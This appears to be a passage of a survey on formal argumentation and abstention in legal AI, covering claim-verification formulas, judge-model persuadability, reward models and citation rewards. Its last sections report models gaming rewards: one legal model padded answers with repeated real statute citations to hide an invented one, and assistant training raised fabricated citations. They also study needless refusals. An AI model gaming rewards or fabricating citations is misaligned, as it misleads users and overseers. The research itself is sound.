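Several of these systems build on a design from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). Given a claim such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain", a language model writes one argument for it and one against. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two. The model then scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is, and a formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

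The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. Unlike in Dung's frameworks, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each has a degree of strength. The framework is a tuple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is the set of arguments, R⁻ the attacks, R⁺ the supports, and τ a function that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1.

Freedman and colleagues used a formula called DF-QuAD. It combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of an argument's attackers into one value, 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), and does the same for its supporters. A side with no arguments counts as 0. The formula then raises the argument's base score b if the combined support s is larger than the combined attack a, and lowers it if a is larger.

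| Comparison | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|
| s > a | b + (1 − b)(s − a) |
| a > s | b − b(a − s) |
| s = a | b |

For example, the claim "you have 30 days to appeal", made to the person who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs, might have a base score of 0.5. The model might support it with the general 30-day rule, scored 0.8, and attack it with the exception for cases against federal agencies, scored 0.4. The claim's strength would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the system would label it true. If the model scored the exception at 0.9 instead, the strength would be 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the system would label the claim false. The label would change only because the model scored the exception differently, even though the law and the facts stayed the same.

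The formula also weighs the exception against the rule, although legally the exception should defeat the rule, as it does in ASPIC+. If both had a score of 1, the claim would stay at 0.5. Repetition can also distort the result. Four attacks scored 0.4 each combine to 0.87, enough to outweigh a support of 0.8, even if all four are the same point in different words.

Formal argumentation adds little when all the pieces of evidence have the same score and none attacks another. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) adapted a related method, ArgRAG, which builds its framework from retrieved passages. With equal weights and no links between sources, the adapted version always returned the answer that most sources gave.

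Freedman and colleagues tested their design on 1,500 true-or-false claims, 500 adapted from each of three question sets. The table gives accuracy for the version with one argument on each side. Each claim starts from the model's own confidence in it in one column and from a neutral 0.5 in the last.

| Model and type of claim | Direct question | Step-by-step prompt | Framework, model's own starting score | Framework, neutral start |
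|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exams | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, medical exams | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

With a neutral start, the verdict depends only on the two arguments, and accuracy drops by seven to nine points. Much of the better version's accuracy therefore came from the model's initial assessment of the claim, made before it wrote any arguments. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) keeps the neutral start but trains the model that writes the arguments, using rewards based on the formula. It also adds "uncertain" as a third verdict.

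Freedman and colleagues present explanation and correction, not accuracy, as the main benefits. When a model reasons step by step in text, the steps it shows need not be the ones that produced its answer. Their method calculates the verdict from the displayed arguments and scores, so these do determine it, although nothing explains why the model chose a particular score, such as 0.4. They also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument in the claim's favour never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of one against it never increases that strength. In one example, a user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from false to true, the correct answer.

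None of this connects a conclusion to an authority, because the model writes both arguments from memory. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web version in which users can change scores, add arguments and upload PDFs they trust. The text of a PDF goes into the model's prompt, so the model can still misstate it. The paper leaves automatically finding relevant sources for future work.

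### How easily do opposing arguments sway a model?

The case for taking the verdict away from the model is stronger when two sides are trying to persuade it. A good judge is open to argument but doesn't simply favour the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested 20 judge set-ups, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the real judges had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer.

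Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument per side, each by a different advocate. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half its trials if only the facts and the law mattered. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge.

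The table shows five of the judges. The second column gives the winning advocate's success rate in the most uneven pairing. For the third column, the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. For the last, each judge first decided without arguments and then, in a fresh prompt, read one argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Most uneven pairing | Result changed after swapping the order | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
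|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano changed its answer in most trials when only the order changed, although it looks the firmest in the second column. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The large closed models resisted one-sided arguments much better, which suggests that their answers reflected an assessment of the case.

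Some of the changes after swapping are ordinary variation between runs. With no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two runs would differ at most about 6% of the time, well below the 18% in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs could differ up to 15% of the time, and its 11% may not be caused by order at all.

A judge can reasonably be swayed by the better argument, especially in cases this close, and the study has no human judges for comparison. It is also unclear whether the judge models preferred legally sounder arguments. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models found it the least persuasive advocate. The models' sensitivity to the order of the parties is easier to criticise, because that order has no legal significance.

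A formula such as DF-QuAD gives the same result regardless of the order of the arguments. But if a model assigns the input scores, an advocate who would have swayed the verdict may sway those scores instead.

### ACAL

This problem appears in ACAL, a system for legal questions that Cao, Ho and colleagues (2026) present in *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning*. ACAL first chooses a team from ten roles, such as prosecutor, judge and paralegal, all played by a language model. It searches a database of legislation and the web for relevant law. Each team member then writes two to five arguments for or against the claim, and a model scores the arguments and identifies which ones support or attack each other.

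If the scores of two opposing arguments differ by less than 0.2, a model decides which argument is stronger. The winner's score rises by up to 0.15 and the loser's falls by the same amount. A formula then computes the claim's strength, starting from a neutral 0.5. If the result is between 0.49 and 0.51, another model, the Final Judge, analyses the case afresh and decides it.

ACAL uses a formula called quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD. It first computes E, the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers. A claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²) if E is positive, and at 0.5 − 0.5 × E²/(1 + E²) if E is negative. In the appeal example, if the support were 0.8 and the attack 0.9, with no link between the two arguments, the claim would end at 0.495, close enough to 0.5 for the Final Judge to take over.

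But the two scores are only 0.1 apart, so a model first has to choose the stronger argument. If it prefers the 30-day rule, the scores become 0.95 and 0.75, the claim ends at 0.52, and the answer is yes. If it prefers the exception, the scores become 0.65 and 1 (assuming a maximum of 1), the claim ends at about 0.45, and the answer is no. In close cases like this one, the model's choice between the two arguments determines the verdict that the formula computes.

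Cao and colleagues tested ACAL on two LegalBench tasks, using two Gemini 2.5 models. One task asks whether a statement is hearsay under the Federal Rules of Evidence. The other asks whether a person's account of their problem belongs in the category "courts", which is closer to sorting text by topic than to legal argument.

| Method | Courts, Flash-Lite | Hearsay, Flash-Lite | Courts, Flash | Hearsay, Flash |
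|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few examples | 57.8% | 69.2% | 65.1% | 75.5% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 69.3% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 77.2% |
| Retrieval | 70.3% | 71.3% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Debate between three models | 69.8% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| ACAL | 70.8% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 76.7% |

ACAL clearly beat the simple prompt in three of the four comparisons, but an ordinary debate with no formal framework did about as well. In a further test with Flash-Lite on the hearsay task, the researchers removed the two steps in which a model settles close contests. Accuracy was then 64.9%, below the simple prompt's 69.2%. Letting a model pick winners between close arguments raised it to 72.8%, and adding the Final Judge as well raised it to 74.5%. Adding only the Final Judge lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 62.8%. No test removed only the argument graph, so the experiment cannot show that the formal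 part helped.

ACAL brings in outside authorities. Its interface links each argument to the passages used, and a user can object that a precedent is irrelevant or overruled. However, ACAL has no separate check that a passage supports the argument citing it. A language model scores the arguments, and its instructions reserve the highest marks for those with "authoritative citations", so a convincing misgrounded citation could raise an argument's score.

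### Statutes as solver rules

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law with a closer link to an external authority. Language models translate the articles of the criminal code and their official interpretations into rules for Z3, the solver that Wang and colleagues used on contracts. The researchers test the rules on decided cases and repair them when the results differ too much from the actual outcomes.

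For each new case, a prosecutor model and a defence lawyer model separately extract the facts and suggest statutes. A neutral model translates their output into logic. The solver discards any article that conflicts with the recorded facts, then determines which clause applies and therefore the range of possible sentences. If nothing fits, the system returns the conflicting conditions for correction. Finally, a judge model uses the solver's result and similar cases to write the verdict and sentence.

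Chen and colleagues tested L4L on two collections of real Chinese cases, LeCaRDv2 and LEEC, against general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and two models built for Chinese law. GPT-5.2, the model L4L runs on, was the strongest comparison model overall. The table shows the results on LeCaRDv2 after they removed parts of the system. Specific provisions define crimes, while general provisions cover matters such as intent and mitigating circumstances.

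| Version | F1, general provisions | F1, specific provisions | Sentencing error, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.1% | 79.0% | 8.3 |
| Without the solver | 25.3% | 61.0% | 20.9 |
| Without the defence lawyer | 37.9% | 69.6% | 13.0 |
| Without the judge model | 39.1% | 79.0% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 31.1% | 75.5% | 8.8 |

Compared with GPT-5.2 alone, the full L4L system scored 8 points higher on general provisions and 3.5 points higher on specific ones, and was half a month more accurate on sentencing. Chen and colleagues take it as proof that formal checking is necessary that removing the solver hurt L4L more than removing any other part. But L4L without its solver is a weak baseline, because it did worse than GPT-5.2 alone on every measure.

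The gain on specific provisions came from suggesting fewer wrong statutes. Precision rose from 71% to 81%, while recall fell from 81% to 77%. Another test changed facts that affect which general provisions apply. L4L identified 62.6% of the affected provisions correctly, compared with 59.6% for GPT-5.2.

A reader can trace an L4L conclusion to a numbered article and a recorded fact, which is much more than they can learn from a score of 0.4. The paper's example shows why both need checking. In the case summary, the defendant handed over 10 grams of MDMA, but the prosecutor and defence models both recorded 6. The solver then correctly found that 6 grams is below the 20-gram threshold for a more serious offence. The mistake made no difference here, but recording 22 grams as 18 would have changed the range of sentences.

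The solver also keeps an article that is merely consistent with the recorded facts, even if those facts don't establish that it applies. The system fills some gaps in the facts with defaults, such as assuming that a defendant is an adult.

The verdict can still depart from the solver's calculation, which is meant to justify it. Chen and colleagues found that the judge model followed the formal result in 94.6% of LeCaRDv2 cases and 97.2% of LEEC cases. L4L also covers only statutes, and Chen and colleagues leave case law for future work.

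### Past cases that nobody has coded

For case law, the obstacle is the work of coding precedents as factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) proposes coding only the new case. A language model then reads each past case in ordinary prose and decides whether the new case's factors cover everything relevant in that past case. If they do, the model lists those that the past case contains. A program builds an argumentation framework from these lists and computes the outcome.

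The framework starts from a default outcome. A past case attacks the default if it had the opposite outcome, and a more detailed past case can attack a less detailed one if their outcomes differ. The program excludes past cases with factors that the new case lacks.

In the paper's example, a bank rejected one credit card applicant who had a limited credit history. It approved another who had a limited history and a low income but a stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval is irrelevant because the new applicant has neither a low income nor a stable job, so the result is rejection.

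Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications rather than legal cases, with ten possible factors. Each of 50 test sets had ten past cases and five new ones, with six to ten factors. The baselines put everything into one prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two possible default outcomes.

| Factors in the new case | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | Framework |
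|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57% | 59% | 35% |
| 7 | 66% | 65% | 45% |
| 8 | 54% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 | 48% | 26% | 84% |
| 10 | 49% | 36% | 97% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows, but the framework's task also gets easier. A new case with all ten factors covers every past case, so a model that always answered "relevant" would be right every time. When the new case has six factors, a past case has about a 6% chance of being relevant, and the models tended to label too many cases relevant.

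The scoring also favours the framework. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the same formal method computes from the true factors, so the framework could go wrong only when a model misread a case. The researchers assigned most outcomes of the past cases at random, so the test doesn't measure whether the decisions were sensible. Models given a single prompt often failed to carry out the procedure, even with instructions.

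A reader can trace a conclusion from this method to particular past cases, which in law would be precedents. But a model still assigns the factors to those cases, and about a fifth of its assignments were wrong even for relevant cases. The design also keeps the text of past cases private, which may suit a bank but not a litigant, who needs to read the decision.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

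In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher suggest that a system should deliver every answer with evidence that someone can check without trusting the model. Their framework, TAIR, draws on proof-carrying code and certifying algorithms, two older ideas in which a program supplies a certificate along with its result. The paper sets out a vision with two illustrative examples and no benchmark.

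In the first example, a user asks whether 474,397,531 is prime. A bare "yes" gives the user nothing to check. A Pratt certificate lists the prime factors of the number minus one (2 × 3 × 5 × 251³) and another number, called the witness, that passes certain tests. Anyone can check the factors and the tests with simple arithmetic, and if they hold, the number is prime. The model also wrote a version of the certificate for the proof checker Lean.

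The second example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case. Deborah Laufer, who tests businesses for compliance with disability law, sued over a hotel's booking website although she never intended to stay there. The question was whether she had the right to sue. A model turned four briefs totalling 164 pages into a graph of 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supports, with the location of each argument in the briefs.

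The model also wrote a program to check the graph. The program confirms that every link connects two existing arguments. It then prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing the order of anything, so it would print the same message for any graph. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to judge whether the check can be trusted.

A valid argument graph is weaker evidence than a valid Pratt certificate, which proves that a number is prime. The graph shows only that the arguments are linked correctly, so an expert still has to judge whether it represents the law accurately. TAIR helps with that judgment by keeping references to the briefs, where a reader can look up each argument. Unlike ACAL and L4L, it lets the user decide whether to accept the answer.

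### Is the framework worth having if the model does as well alone?

The evidence that formal verdicts improve accuracy is weak. GPT-4o did slightly better on medical claims without a framework, and ACAL was about as accurate as an informal debate. L4L has the best result, but its lead over GPT-5.2 on specific crimes was small. If a model's unaided judgment is better than its scores for separate arguments, a formula that relies on those scores will make it less accurate, as the neutral start did for GPT-4o. That could happen more often as models improve.

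The remaining benefit is that a person can inspect and contest a step. The answer "you have 30 days" alone gives them little to object to, but if they can also see that the exception for federal agencies scored only 0.4, they can ask why, and correcting the score changes the answer. A model can also list its reasons in ordinary text, but removing one of them doesn't necessarily change its conclusion.

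How much this helps in practice is unknown. Freedman and colleagues leave testing with people to future work, and Cao and colleagues illustrate a user's intervention with a single case. The mathematical guarantee also applies equally to good and bad objections. Under DF-QuAD, a user who mistakenly cut the exception's score from 0.4 to 0.1 would raise the strength of the 30-day claim from 0.7 to 0.85.

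Some steps are much easier to contest than others. A reader can check L4L's 6 grams against the case file and its 20-gram threshold against the official interpretation, but has no document to consult on whether an argument deserves a score of 0.4 or 0.9.

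## Can models be trained to stop when no authority supports an argument?

Training can make models abstain more often when they lack a supporting authority, but it can also make them decline questions they could have answered. In two legal studies from September and October 2026, researchers removed the right authority from the sources and then tested models on them. The models in both studies scored or chose between ready-made texts, so neither study shows whether a trained model would stop while drafting an argument.

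### When does answering pay?

Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", and a model trained on such scores learns to argue even when its support is weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how confident it should be before it answers.

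Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p > c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the model should answer if it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 1, it should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, if it is more than 90% likely.

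The table applies these penalties to invented results for 100 requests for a supporting case.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −300 |
| Argues selectively | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55 | 45 | −35 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that always argues scores best when wrong answers aren't penalized. A penalty of 9 points per wrong answer makes the model that never argues score best, because the selective model loses 90 points for its 10 wrong answers.

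In practice, changing the penalty for wrong answers can take a model from almost never abstaining to almost always abstaining. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a small model could either answer a grade-school maths problem or say that it didn't know. About 70.1% of its answers were right before this training, so the break-even penalty was 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.34. The trained model abstained on only 1% to 3% of problems when the penalty was below that, but on at least 99% when it was four times the break-even value, including most of the problems it could have solved.

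*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and rewards it for both correct answers and accurate confidence estimates. A user could then decide how much confidence to require.

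In legal research, a program can check that a cited case exists, but it usually can't tell whether a model was right to abstain, because it can't confirm that no case anywhere supports the claim. Researchers avoid this problem by giving the model a closed set of sources and removing the one it needs.

### Training a legal reward model

A reward model scores answers, and those scores can guide another model's training. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built one meant to give higher scores to supported answers, and to abstention when the sources are insufficient.

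The experiment used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. Each question had six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the right passage, and three left out both that passage and others on the same topic. Four language models answered every question from every set, producing 2,400 answers.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the answers. It first decided whether each one attempted the question or abstained. It compared the attempts with the passages, using four labels that the instructions illustrated with examples like these:

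| Label | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Tenants must give written notice before ending a lease | The tenant can end the lease after giving written notice |
| Partially supported | The same | The tenant can do so, and the landlord must pay damages |
| Unsupported | A discussion of deadlines for appeals | The tenant can end the lease after giving written notice |
| Contradicted | Tenants must give written notice before ending a lease | The tenant can end the lease without notice |

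GPT-OSS-120B also compared each attempt with an expert's reference answer to judge whether it was correct and complete. The researchers used the labels to pair better attempts with worse ones. They ranked abstaining above answering when the right passage was missing and below it when the passage was present. They broke any remaining ties by support, then correctness, then completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs, 957 of which were decided by whether the model should have answered at all.

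The untrained models abstained correctly on 95% of questions when the passages were random, but on only 74% when a keyword search had picked passages that resembled the question. Legal research usually produces the harder situation, in which the cases are on the right topic but don't settle the point.

Franzone and colleagues trained several models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often their best model, Ministral-8B, preferred the better answer (guessing would score 50%) after training on legal pairs, general pairs from an existing benchmark, or both.

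| Training data | Preferred the better answer |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| General and legal pairs | 66.0% |
| General and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

In the legal pairs, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so a model could learn to judge responses by length. The researchers therefore rewrote the pairs. Where abstaining was correct, they replaced the short refusal with a longer one that explained why. Where abstaining was wrong, they replaced the needless refusal with an answer a model had written without using the passages. They also rewrote the test pairs.

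That second replacement makes the 84.9% hard to interpret. More than half of the original test pairs checked whether the reward model would penalise a needless refusal, but the rewritten versions check whether it penalises an ungrounded answer. One model wrote the replacements for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from the reward model detecting that model's style.

The general benchmark gives better evidence because the researchers did not alter its test pairs. Training raised Ministral-8B's preference for abstaining from 30% to 78% when the passages lacked the answer, and its preference for answering from 74% to 93% when they contained it. Each figure rests on about 50 pairs or fewer, but together they show that a reward model can improve at both abstaining and answering. On the whole benchmark, the trained Ministral-8B scored 73%, while three ready-made reward models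 scored between 46% and 61%.

The gains held only partly on US law. On the housing questions from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% for Ministral-8B, which had answered "yes" almost every time before training. Its accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, but with only 117 questions, that could be due to chance. Two Qwen models gained less than three points on either test. The models always received the right passage and chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, so these tests don't measure whether abstention carries over to US law.

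No lawyers checked the labels. When three other language models relabelled the answers, the four judges agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was an attempt, but only modestly (a kappa of 0.38) on how well the passages supported it, which is the question that matters most for misgrounding.

### Choosing a holding when the right one is missing

Demir measured how often current models choose an authority when none of the options is right. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that each cite a case and state its holding. The holding is blanked out, and a model has to pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option for when none of them fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, so that the sixth option was correct.

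The study compared six ordinary generative models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
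| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks but abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. Among the generative models, Gemini 3.8 Flash best balanced these two kinds of error. Demir ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings and did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models, which may do better. But Demir cites an earlier benchmark in which training for reasoning sometimes made abstention worse.

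Two models can check each other. On its own, Gemini gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of a held-out set of questions. Accepting its answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 questions, a lawyer would avoid 9 wrong citations but do about 10 more unnecessary reviews. That is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as an unnecessary review, and a citation that could bring sanctions surely is.

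Demir also trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 similar questions with the correct answers. Needless abstentions fell from 58.1% to 7.2%, while wrong picks rose from 21.8% to 38.1%. Besides answering more often, the model became better at telling questions with a right holding from questions without one. Given one of each, the probability that it rated "none" as more likely for the question without a right holding rose from 0.66 to 0.89. Models can therefore be trained to abstain, at least when they choose from a short list. Demir notes that authority can be missing in other ways, for example when a court has overruled the case or the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

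### Earning a citation reward without using the source

Developers have rewarded models for citing sources since at least 2022, when DeepMind trained GopherCite to support its answers with quotations. *DR Tulu* (2025) used a judge model to score each claim in an answer. A claim gets full marks if the cited text fully supports it, half marks if the support is partial, and none otherwise. A claim without a citation gets full marks if the judge model classifies it as not needing one.

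A model rewarded for passing a support check can earn the reward by attaching a matching passage to a claim it wrote from memory, or by making only safe statements of the general rule. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites. It rewards only the final choice, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show a legal model gaming such a reward. They trained it on Chinese cases and rewarded it for the share of its statute citations that matched real provisions. An answer that cites two real statutes and one invented one scores 67%. Citing each real statute four more times raises the score to 91%, because 10 of the 11 citations are then real, even though the answer still cites the invented statute.

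The model learned to do this. Its citation reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934 and its citations per answer from 3.18 to 12.46. Its score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. Hu and colleagues got better results when they switched off the citation reward once performance on separate questions stopped improving. The model then averaged 4.27 citations per answer, and its statute score reached 0.681. Counting each statute only once would remove this loophole, but not the others.

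Ordinary training may already encourage fake citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with versions trained further to be useful assistants. On questions about US case law, science and medicine, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before that training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained versions. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, because they contained more citations. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", since the models may just have been following the instruction to cite, and the study did not vary the reward during training.

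### Could a formal test of precedent be the reward?

Rewards for legal reasoning mostly rely on another model's judgment. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), for example, a language model grades legal validity, and *LexReward* (2026) scores style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning. A formal test could replace part of that judgment. Given coded cases, a program could use Horty's models to compute whether precedent forces a result, and reward a language model for claiming neither more nor less than that. The program could also check an abstention by confirming that no precedent in the file forces a result, but it couldn't rule out precedents outside the file.

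No one seems to have published an attempt to train a model this way. The closest proposal is *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), in which a language model would translate legal texts into a formal program. A checker would give full marks if the program passed its tests, partial marks if it was only well formed, and none otherwise. Heydari and Leowald discuss Horty's account but build their system on rules instead of ranked reasons, and they leave analogies between cases to future work. They have not tested the design. They argue that a model could not exploit the checker, but accept that a program can pass while encoding the wrong rule.

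Related experiments have produced mixed results. Deveci and colleagues' small model improved when a program checked its solutions to symbolic argument problems. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, rewarding a model for arguments that led the formula to the right verdict raised accuracy only from 58.5% to 59.1% on one set of claims and from 40.6% to 42.6% on another. Training the model that scores the arguments raised accuracy more, to 67.7% on the first set. None of those arguments came from retrieved sources.

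A model could game a reward based on precedent if it also coded the facts as factors. In the invented trade secret dispute, neither precedent forces a result. But if the model left out the plaintiff's disclosure in negotiations (F1), the program would find that Case A requires a win for the plaintiff and reward the model for saying so. The factors would therefore have to come from people or from a separately checked record.

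The trade-off between arguing and abstaining would also arise again. A single precedent settles only a tiny fraction of possible disputes, so a model trained on random disputes and a few precedents could score almost perfectly by always answering "open". The training set would need a deliberate mix of forced and open disputes, including pairs that differ by a single factor.
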